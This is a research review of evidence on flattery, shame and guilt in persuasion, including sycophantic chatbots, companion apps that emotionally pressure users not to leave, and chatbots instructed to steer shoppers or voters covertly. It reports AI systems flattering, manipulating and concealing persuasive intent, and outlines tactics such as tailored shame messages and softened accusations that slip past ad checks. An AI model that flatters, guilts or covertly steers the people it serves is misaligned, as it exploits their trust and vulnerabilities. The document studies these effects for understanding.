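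*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where other people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

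After the real conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who got the critical response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one.

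In both the live conversations and the imagined disputes, people also trusted the sycophantic chatbot about 6–9% more and said they were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair", although it had taken their side.

But these experiments tested endorsement more than compliments. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies and found that a warm, human style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The experiments also exaggerate what an advertiser could gain from flattery, because they compared sycophantic replies with critical ones. An advertiser who doesn't flatter customers will usually write about price and opening hours, with no reason to criticize their behavior. Cheng and colleagues did not use neutral replies because people often took them as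 approval.

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues studied how chatbots affect political attitudes on four polarized issues. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard chatbots had no effect in that study, but chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic, or to challenge the user, sometimes shifted the attitudes people reported. Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is evidence that an AI system can improve someone's self-image in a short conversation, which is the first step in a message like the gym's. But the chatbots did not then ask people to buy something or vote a certain way.

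Sun and Wang (2026) come closer to separating flattery from agreement. In their study of attitudes towards self-driving cars, also summarised by Conlon and Schwardmann, a chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained trust but left their attitudes largely unchanged. A sender who wants trust may therefore do better to agree with readers than to compliment them.

### When sycophantic advice leaves choices alone

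Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In March 2026, about 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest, how much to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either straight away, after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to one with an added instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

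The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people more than it criticised them in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, it moved the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Without a chatbot, the two sides' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the gap would widen.

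The likely reason is that 38% of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and many were useful. People's answers became more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that regular users expect a chatbot to take their side and discount what it says accordingly. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

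Sycophancy still had an effect. With the extra instruction, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared, although the two sides did not end up further apart than people who had no chatbot. The balance of arguments mattered most. Conlon and Schwardmann found that flattery was a weaker predictor of how much choices converged than either agreement or the share of supportive arguments. They also found no sign that supportive remarks made opposing arguments or facts easier to accept. Both findings are correlational, since the extra instruction increased flattery, agreement and one-sidedness together.

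People didn't want the extra sycophancy either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues. The studies' different comparisons probably explain this, since people can dislike criticism without wanting ever more praise. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took people's side in a painful quarrel with one that blamed them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a friendly chatbot with an even friendlier one.

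*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken conversations about feminism, a subject closer to people's identities. The 616 participants, all in the UK, either recorded their own views on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, or discussed the question with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. When the model was told to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people almost one point towards that view on an 11-point scale, compared with about 0.4 points the other way when it argued the opposite.

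Frantzi and colleagues then had another model judge whether the chatbot had been sycophantic in each conversation, meaning that it reinforced the user's opinion without seriously challenging it. People enjoyed the sycophantic conversations more, felt that the chatbot shared their views, and found it more persuasive. But sycophancy was not associated with how much their opinions changed. If a campaign asked voters how convincing its chatbot was, their answers could easily reflect how much they enjoyed the conversation rather than whether it changed their opinions.

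The lack of an association is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade. The researchers didn't assign people to sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations, and the proportions they report imply that only about 40 of the 452 conversations were non-sycophantic. With so few for comparison, the plausible range for the average difference between the two groups runs from about half a point in one direction to nearly half a point in the other. That range includes effects as large as the one the chatbot had when it argued that feminism had gone too far.

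### What flattery is worth to a sender

The results fit together reasonably well if flattery mainly improves people's mood and their opinion of the flatterer, while their decisions depend more on the rest of the message. Of the three explanations, liking has the most support, and the idea that people repay compliments has the least. A flattering label could have a larger effect because it changes how people see themselves, but the praise has to be believable and match the request.

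Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that endorsement, as distinct from a compliment, can change people's judgement of their own conduct, especially when the alternative is criticism. This suggests that a campaign could make supporters surer of their beliefs by agreeing with them, which might help with donations and turnout. Agreement seems less likely to convert opponents, since a chatbot that endorses their views is arguing for the other side.

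Trust and return visits are worth most to a sender who will contact people again. Suppose a campaign emails 10,000 supporters every month, and 2% of those still on the list give $25 each time. If 2% of the list unsubscribes after each email, a year of emails raises about $53,800. If regular, believable praise cuts the unsubscribe rate to 1%, the total rises to about $56,800. That is 5.6% more, even though the praise doesn't make anyone more likely to give in response to a particular email. A one-off advertisement, such as one for a sofa, doesn't gain from keeping its audience in this way.

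A company that sells advertising inside a chatbot has more to gain from flattery, because it earns more each time a user returns. The 13% increase in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues was in people's stated willingness to come back, not in actual visits, but even a much smaller increase in visits would be valuable across hundreds of millions of users. The benefit to the advertiser is less clear. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it took her side may also trust the gym advertised below its answer, or she may treat the advertisement like any other.

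Praise may also become less effective as more senders use it. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right that people allow for the amount of sycophancy they are used to, praise influences them mainly when it exceeds what they expect. All 102 other models they checked flattered users on average. Someone whose chatbot praises every question she asks may not be much moved by a gym ad that praises her discipline.

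An advertiser could test what fitted praise adds by randomly sending each customer one of four messages: one with no praise, one with a compliment that would suit anybody, one with a compliment fitted to the customer's own record, and one with a compliment fitted to someone else's. If only liking matters, the general and fitted compliments should both beat the message without praise by about the same amount. If the label matters, the fitted compliment should do best, but only when the request matches the compliment. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a rise in sign-ups from 5% to 6% would take about 8,300 customers per message. The advertiser should also count sign-ups for at least a week, since the flattering store's advantage in Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment appeared only after three days.

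## Evidence on shame and guilt

Flattery helps senders mainly by making readers like them. Shame rarely does that, so a shame appeal has to make readers want to escape a bad feeling and then offer an action that seems to end it. In one large political experiment, mailings that used this kind of pressure had a bigger effect than any others researchers had tested. In other settings, the pressure mostly made people angry at the sender.

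### What decides whether shame works

People who feel ashamed believe they have lost standing with others, or would lose it if others knew. If a message offers a way to regain that standing, acting on it brings relief. A non-voter, for example, can vote in the coming election, and the public record will then show that they voted. If the action is out of reach or wouldn't repair anything, the reader still feels ashamed and has to deal with the feeling some other way, such as by deleting the message or deciding that the sender had no business raising the subject.

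Reactance is people's tendency to resist when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, cite research in which telling people "don't litter" led to more littering than telling them nothing, and "don't you dare litter" led to even more. They also note that health messages about smoking, alcohol, drugs and diet often make people less likely to comply.

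Whether readers comply or resist seems to depend mostly on whether the remedy is easy and the charge seems fair. This is an interpretation, since none of the experiments described here varied both conditions while keeping everything else the same. It would explain why the message about Odell's street should work better than the one about the photos. Voting takes half an hour, while the gym's remedy is months of exercise, which can't change photos that already exist. Readers are also more likely to accept a duty to vote than a duty to have a flat stomach.

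Guilt appeals have an advantage on both counts, since the reader can check whether the act happened and can often put it right.

### The Michigan letters

Gerber and colleagues ran their experiment before Michigan's August 2006 primary. They chose 180,002 households from the state's voter list, leaving out anyone who had not voted in the November 2004 general election. They also left out households likely to vote by post or to prefer the Democratic primary, which had few real contests. Eleven days before the election, they sent each of about 80,000 households one of four letters and sent nothing to the other 99,999.

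All four letters told people to do their civic duty and vote. The "Civic Duty" letter added almost nothing else. The "Hawthorne" letter said researchers would check public records to see who voted but would keep the results private. The "Self" letter listed which household members had voted in two elections in 2004 and promised an updated chart after the primary. The "Neighbors" letter also did this for people living nearby, which implied that the neighbours would see the recipient's record.

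| Letter | Turnout | Difference from no letter, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | – |
| Civic Duty | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Hawthorne | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Self | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| Neighbors | 37.8% | 8.1 |

An increase of 8.1 percentage points means 81 extra votes per 1,000 registered voters. The number per letter is higher because each letter went to a household, which had about two voters on average. The researchers calculated that the Neighbors letter produced 3,106 extra votes from about 20,000 letters, or about 155 per 1,000 letters.

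That figure compares the letter with sending nothing. The Civic Duty letter is a better baseline for judging the effect of social pressure, because it also asked people to vote but was generic. The Neighbors letter beat it by 6.3 points, or about 120 extra votes per 1,000 letters. Gerber and colleagues estimated that, at 30 cents a letter, each extra vote cost $1.93, compared with about $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign.

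They also used the experiment to test a theory of why people vote. In the standard model, a person votes if *pB + D > C*. Here *p* is the chance that a single vote decides the election, *B* is what the person gains if their side wins, *D* is the satisfaction of voting, and *C* is the trouble it takes. Since *p* is tiny, the decision comes down to *D* and *C*. Gerber and colleagues split *D* into private satisfaction, written here as *S*, and feelings that depend on other people finding out. A person then votes if:

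*pB + β₁S + απ + β₃πS > C*

In this version, *π* is the person's estimate of the chance that others will learn whether they voted, and *α* is how much they care about that. The letters were meant to raise *π*. *β₃* is positive if exposure strengthens people's private sense of duty and negative if it undermines it, as rewards can undermine students' interest in a subject. If *β₃* were negative enough, threatening to reveal whether dutiful citizens voted could make them less likely to vote. Gerber and colleagues compared frequent and occasional voters and found *β₃* to be about zero, meaning that the pressure had much the same underlying effect on both groups.

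The letters met both conditions unusually well. Recipients could easily make amends by voting, and the promised chart would show that they had. The charge was also true. Gerber and colleagues used paper records to correct apparent errors in the voter list, and dropped voters whose entries they could not fix. They also removed everyone who had missed the 2004 general election, so the chart credited every recipient with at least one vote. Most recipients thought of themselves as voters, with some reason.

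The experiment did not use AI, and its letters did not promote a candidate. The letters were personalized only with public records. The experiment also did not measure how recipients felt. Some may have voted out of shame, and others because they looked forward to seeing their names on the chart. A list of which neighbours vote is also interesting enough to get a letter read.

### Pride compared with shame

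Before the local elections of November 2007, a political scientist sent postcards to households in three towns to compare the effects of shame and pride on turnout. In Ely, Iowa, the card warned that the local newspaper would name everyone who did not vote. In Monticello, Iowa, and Holland, Michigan, it promised that the newspaper would name everyone who voted. Turnout was 6.9 percentage points higher among people who received the shaming card. The pride card raised turnout by 4.7 points in Monticello and by 0.9 in Holland, where the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

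The shaming card worked on both regular and occasional voters, but the pride card worked only on people who had voted in at least two of three earlier elections. That makes sense, because a promised place on the list means little to someone who doesn't expect to vote.

Each town received only one kind of card, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the cards from differences between the towns. Only 395 households in Ely received a card. If Holland is left out, the two cards worked about equally well. Local election officials raised concerns after the vote, so the newspapers never printed the names.

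Gerber, Green and Larimer (2010), in *An Experiment Testing The Relative Effectiveness Of Encouraging Voter Participation*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing whether each person's letter mentioned an election they had voted in or one they had missed. Both kinds of letter had a strong effect on turnout, but mentioning a missed election worked significantly better. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates social programmes, points out that recipients must have paid attention to what the letter said about them, and were not just reacting to being watched.

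This is probably the best evidence here for a guilt appeal, because the letter named one omission and offered a chance to make up for it. The letter resembles the invented message about the missed council vote more than the one about the whole street. A campaign with a voter file could have an LLM write such a message to every resident who missed an election, and the facts would usually be right.

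### Later elections and backlash

Few people vote in a summer primary, so a letter can reach many people who would not otherwise vote. Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Social Pressure and Voting*, sent the Neighbors letter before Wisconsin's hotly contested 2012 recall election. They found smaller but still sizable effects, especially among people who seldom vote. Recipients were also more likely to vote in the presidential election several months later. The effects were similar whether the letter used partisan or nonpartisan wording.

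VoteAmerica's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* found that mobilisation effects are 33–76% smaller in high-profile elections. With a reduction of that size, the Neighbors letter would raise turnout by 1.9 to 5.4 percentage points, or about 37 to 104 extra votes per 1,000 letters. This estimate is rough because the 33–76% range also covers phone calls, text messages and canvassing. The effect could be smaller still in a race where nearly everyone already plans to vote.

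Turnout records don't show what recipients think of the sender. Many people who got the Neighbors letter in Michigan called the number on it and demanded to be taken off the researchers' mailing list. A candidate has more to lose from such reactions than a researcher does. Dolan (2013), in *Using social pressure to drive voter turnout often backfires*, reports research by the political scientists Richard Matland and Gregg Murray in which social pressure led to a backlash against the candidate.

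Even a small backlash could cancel the benefit. Suppose Odell sends 1,000 Neighbors letters to households where 60% of voters support him, and they work as well as they did in Michigan. Of the 155 extra votes, he gets 93 and his opponent gets 62, a net gain of 31. About 725 people in those households now vote. If 16 of them are annoyed enough to switch to his opponent, the margin shifts 32 votes against him, leaving him slightly worse off than if he had sent nothing. If he writes only to households where 90% support him, his net gain is 124 votes, and 62 people would have to switch to cancel that gain.

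By this calculation, a campaign has reason to send shame appeals to its supporters, who are also least likely to complain about them publicly, and to hide who sent them. A group with a bland name could shame Odell's supporters into voting without anyone blaming Odell.

Harshness may not be necessary. In another large field experiment, among women, letters designed to provoke less resentment raised turnout just as much as heavy-handed ones. If that holds generally, most of the effect comes from mentioning the voting record, and adding an insult does not raise turnout further.

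### Guilt in selling and fundraising

Commercial websites often use a small-scale version of the same pressure called confirm-shaming, in which visitors can decline an offer only by clicking a button that makes them look foolish. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the example "No, I like paying full price". Visitors can avoid the shame by accepting with one click, but most can see that the accusation is absurd. The button may work mainly on people who are hurrying or undecided. An LLM could write a separate label for each visitor. If a gym knew that a member worried about how they looked in photos, it could replace "No thanks" with "No, I'm happy with my photos", which would be much harder to dismiss.

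For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and organisations sent during the 2020 US election cycle. They looked for six tactics that senders use to get people to open emails, three of them actively deceptive. An earlier version of the research covered about 100,000 emails, and GESIS's *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails* reports that most used at least one of the six tactics.

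The audit suggests that a model trained to imitate past fundraising emails would learn manipulative tactics. It measured deception and clickbait, so it doesn't show how often campaigns shame people or whether shaming them raises money.

Shame can also raise more money at first but less over time. In the earlier example, monthly emails to 10,000 supporters raised about $53,800 in a year, with 2% giving $25 each time and 2% unsubscribing. If a harsher style persuaded 2.2% to give but made 4% unsubscribe, it would raise about $1,300 more in the first six months but about $600 less over the full year. The list would also shrink to about 6,100 people instead of 7,800. A charity should care about these later losses, even if a campaign that closes in November may not.

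The best-known data on guilt in fundraising conversations suggest the same conclusion, but they are hard to interpret. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) analysed 1,017 online conversations in which one paid participant tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. Both participants were human, and the chatbot in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) was later built on the same conversations. Petrova and colleagues had three LLMs label each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages as one of 41 strategies or as ordinary conversation.

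Guilt was the only strategy associated with significantly fewer donations. People donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations where the main labelling model found a guilt appeal, compared with 56.0% of the others. The average donation was also lower, $0.67 compared with $2.34. In one typical example, the persuader mentions children dying of hunger and asks, "Don't you want to help stop that?" People donated in 72.2% of the conversations where the persuader offered something in return, such as matching the donation.

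These figures don't prove that guilt put people off. A persuader whose partner happily agrees to give has no need to make them feel guilty, while one who has already heard two refusals may try it as a last resort. The timing of the appeals suggests that this happened often:

| First guilt appeal | Conversations | Share that ended in a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
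| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| None | 913 | 56.0% |

Early guilt appeals are the fairest test because the persuader has had less time to meet resistance. The donation rate was still about 10 percentage points lower after early guilt appeals than without guilt, but with only 37 conversations, that difference could easily be chance. Petrova and colleagues found that guilt predicted fewer donations even after they adjusted for how positive and interested the other person sounded. However, they averaged these ratings over the whole conversation, including replies to the guilt appeal, so the adjustment can't show whether the appeal or the resistance came first.

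The labels are another weakness. All three models gave a drop of about 23 points, but the three agreed that guilt was present in only 16 conversations. The evidence on how people replied is clearer. Replies immediately after a guilt appeal were on average far cooler than replies to other kinds of persuasion, and just over 27% of them were negative. That fits the idea that people resent unfair blame, since a stranger on the internet has no good grounds for blaming someone for world hunger.

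### Chatbots that plead with users to stay

The closest evidence on AI-written appeals to guilt comes from companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two people checked each of the 1,200 replies for emotional manipulation.

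*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) to users' goodbyes on five apps. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none in 200 replies, so the rate across all six was about 31%. The paper's abstract still gives an older figure of 43%, which does not match these counts. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) used the 37% figure, and De Freitas (2026) described it as "over one-third" when announcing a webinar on the research.

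About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others told users that they were leaving too soon, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. Only some of these tactics are guilt appeals, so the overall rate of manipulative replies overstates how often the apps used guilt.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

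| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The paper's headline result, that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. The hint worked through curiosity rather than guilt. When the chatbot appealed to guilt by saying "I exist solely for you, remember?" and begging the user to stay, people sent about four times as many messages as they did after the neutral reply, but still less than one message per person on average.

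Guilt did not explain even this increase. The researchers measured guilt, anger, curiosity and enjoyment, and found that anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the manipulative replies. Many were arguing with the chatbot or saying goodbye again. About three quarters of those who replied to a manipulative message repeated that they wanted to leave. After the plea of need, 54% replied politely and 21% pushed back.

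The plea of need also made people much more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others. It meets neither condition, because most users don't believe they wrong a chatbot by logging off, and the only remedy is to stay for as long as the chatbot keeps asking. But a company that measured only the next ten minutes would record the plea as a success, because the number of messages went up.

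The hint is more tempting for a company, because it kept people longest without making them significantly more likely to quit. But according to De Freitas's 2026 summary, people become less curious when they perceive manipulative intent. The finding suggests that a system trained to keep users talking would not necessarily learn to use guilt, and that training it on cancellations as well would tend to steer it away from guilt.

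Fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot may be too short for guilt to develop, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge. A further experiment found no difference between five-minute and 15-minute conversations, but it tested only the hint, not guilt. People usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to. The Harvard Gazette reports that in De Freitas's earlier research, about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their AI companion. Someone who has said goodnight to the same chatbot every evening for a year might find "please don't leave" much harder to ignore.

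### Shame about an inferred insecurity

None of these experiments tested an AI-written message that shames a particular person about an inferred insecurity. The Michigan letters were tailored to each recipient, but AI did not write them. The companion apps' replies were AI-written, but in the experiments everyone in a group received the same line. In the donation conversations, people improvised with strangers.

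The Michigan result is therefore weak evidence of how well the gym's message would work. The letters relied on facts that recipients could not dispute, while the gym relies on a guess, and in the earlier example only 28% of the people flagged had the insecurity. For the rest, the message would be wrong as well as rude. People who do have the insecurity have another reason to resent the message, because they never told the gym about it.

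A correct guess could also make shame more powerful than anything in these experiments. The voting letters appealed to a duty that many people accept but seldom think about. Someone who avoids cameras already believes the photos matter, so the gym can skip the hardest part of a shame appeal and go straight to the remedy. A sender could also choose a more convincing remedy than months of exercise, such as a photo-editing app that offers to fix last year's pictures tonight for $4.99. That offer meets the first condition very well, and a reader who already feels ashamed may not question whether the criticism is fair.

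An LLM can also soften the accusation until it no longer sounds like one. "Lots of people feel the way you do about photos" is kinder than the gym's version, but it still implies that the sender knows how readers feel and that they should buy something because of it. If it works like the gentler turnout letters, this wording could keep most of the effect while provoking fewer complaints. It would also be harder for readers and ad-checking software to recognise as a shame appeal.

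### Harm to people who are already vulnerable

These experiments provide much more evidence about what senders gain than about how shaming affects the people who receive the messages. The Michigan researchers counted votes, which did not distinguish people who voted cheerfully from those who had dreaded their neighbours' reaction for a week. Average effects can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a message makes 2% of its readers feel much worse for a month, the average mood across all readers will hardly change.

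Some people in the companion experiment found the replies upsetting for reasons the researchers could not have known. In a Reddit discussion, one participant wrote that the chatbot reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if the participant left, and of another ex who had been violent. Others called it clingy or possessive. These few comments came from people who chose to post, so they can't show how common such reactions were, but they do show that a line most people find silly can remind someone of a frightening experience.

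De Freitas and colleagues recommend that future research examine adolescents and users who depend on an AI companion for emotional support. They also cite their earlier finding that a small percentage of companion users disclose mental health crises to chatbots, which often respond inadequately or harmfully. This finding is evidence that vulnerable people use these apps, but not that guilt appeals harm them.

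These studies also leave open whether social pressure weakens or strengthens with repeated use, since Gerber and colleagues sent one letter and the chatbot experiments lasted minutes. An advertising system could show the same person a shaming message every evening, and would have a commercial reason to do so if that person kept clicking. The people who respond most strongly may also be the hardest to study, since someone ashamed enough to hide from cameras may not volunteer for an experiment about shame.

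## Whether recipients notice, and whether labels help

Readers can defend themselves against flattery and shame by recognising what the sender is doing and discounting it. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called what people know about attempts to persuade them "persuasion knowledge". A customer who hears a salesman praise her taste can ask herself why he would say so. This protects her only if she notices the attempt and acts differently as a result.

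A banner advertisement is fairly easy to recognise because it sits in its own box, as the advertisements in ChatGPT still do. But a conversation has no such boundary. A chatbot asked about running shoes could promote one pair in the same friendly sentences that answer the question, and change its pitch when the user objects. Most of its answers may be useful, so the user has no obvious moment to become suspicious.

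Recipients of a tailored message also can't compare it with what others received. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that a party can privately make contradictory promises to different voters, because its opponents can't dispute promises they never see. Similarly, a gym can tell each member that they are unusually disciplined, without any of them seeing that the others received the same compliment.

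### A chatbot that works for the seller

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether shoppers notice this kind of steering. In two experiments at Princeton, 2,012 American e-book readers browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and chose one to receive. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so shoppers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

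One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the first of these four, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the second, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third talked to the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored". For the last, the chatbot had instructions to persuade subtly and hide its intent.

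| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuading, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
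| Persuading subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Chatbots instructed to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the five models did not differ significantly. Switching from a search page to a neutral chatbot made little difference, so the effect came from the instruction to persuade.

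The share of people who chose a promoted book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so labels may help somewhat. The comparison is also across two experiments run about two weeks apart. More than half of the people told about the promotion still chose a promoted book.

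Most people didn't notice the steering. About 11% reported bias even with the search page or the neutral chatbot, and most of the books they named weren't sponsored. The share reporting bias was only slightly higher with the subtle chatbot, and the difference could be chance. When people did notice the persuading chatbot's bias, 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. The share who kept it did not differ significantly between conditions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had produced real conviction. That conclusion seems too strong, because most people in every condition preferred the dollar, even though the books in the catalogue had an average price of $7.40.

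The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, so most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. They had apparently read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book but not as a reason to doubt what the chatbot told them.

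Salvi and colleagues also had three LLMs classify the chatbots' tactics. The persuading chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book lavishly, but its success was associated mainly with disparaging the alternatives. People were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to all the non-sponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated both kinds alike. The difference was about 19 points for describing the non-sponsored books blandly and about 12 for personalization, which meant connecting a book to tastes the person had mentioned.

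These figures don't prove that the tactics caused the choices, because the models picked their tactics as each conversation developed. For example, a reader who asks "Which of these should I skip?" prompts the model to add caveats, and may also be more willing to take advice. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to establish cause.

The experiments also did not isolate flattery or shame, neither of which was among the eleven tactics. A line such as "perfect for a reader with your taste" would probably have counted as personalization, as would "you said you like crime novels", so the results don't separate any effect of the compliment from that of a useful match.

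### Eight weeks of covert argument

The book buyers had asked for recommendations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion on people who had not asked about the topic. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

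For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, participants in one of those groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by only one point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

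The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, although Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic close to everyday talk about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version of the platform. Even so, 40% of the covert chatbot's users never saw the covert message, and the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

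But the lack of openings doesn't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert argument shifted the views of people who received it only about a fifth as much as the open conversation did. The passages mentioning basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

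The comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone might have read a covert remark weeks before the final survey. The effect of an open conversation also fades, and most of it was gone five to ten months later in the 2026 experiments that compared AI with elite debaters.

Users of the covert chatbot felt slightly more strongly that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it about as much as the others during the study.

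### What concealment costs the sender

In both studies, covert persuasion was weaker than open persuasion. Telling the bookselling chatbot to be subtle cut its advantage over the search page by about half, from 38.8 points to 18.3. In the basic income study, the covert effect was about 90% smaller than the open one.

Opportunity probably explains much of this difference. The book buyers were about to choose between products they mostly didn't know and had asked for help, so the chatbot could steer them in every conversation, and they could act on its advice at once. People who were planning a trip or writing an email gave the other chatbot no reason to bring up basic income. Covert persuasion therefore looks more useful for selling than for changing political opinions. A voter who asks a chatbot whom to vote for is in much the same position as the book buyers, but such requests made up about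 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

A chatbot has more chances to flatter someone than to make an argument, because it can praise almost any question. It still needs a suitable moment to use that praise to ask for money or a vote.

The two studies also suggest that people can recognise persuasion and still give in to it. Participants rated the open basic-income chatbot as far more biased than a chatbot that discussed autumn with them, yet many changed their minds. The bookselling chatbot did better with a warning and labels (55.5%) than when it hid its intent (40.7%). Senders may have other reasons to hide their intent, such as avoiding complaints, but they don't seem to need secrecy to persuade people. Labels that only reveal an attempt to persuade may therefore offer little protection.

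Outside auditors may be better than users at catching a covert instruction. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. Auditing tailored messages would be harder, because auditors would need to pose as people with many different profiles.

### Labels about authorship and targeting

Some laws require the simplest kind of label, a statement that an AI wrote the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and didn't name an author to the rest. The messages raised support by an average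 of 9.74 points out of 100, and the stated author made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label probably changed the effect by less than two points in either direction.

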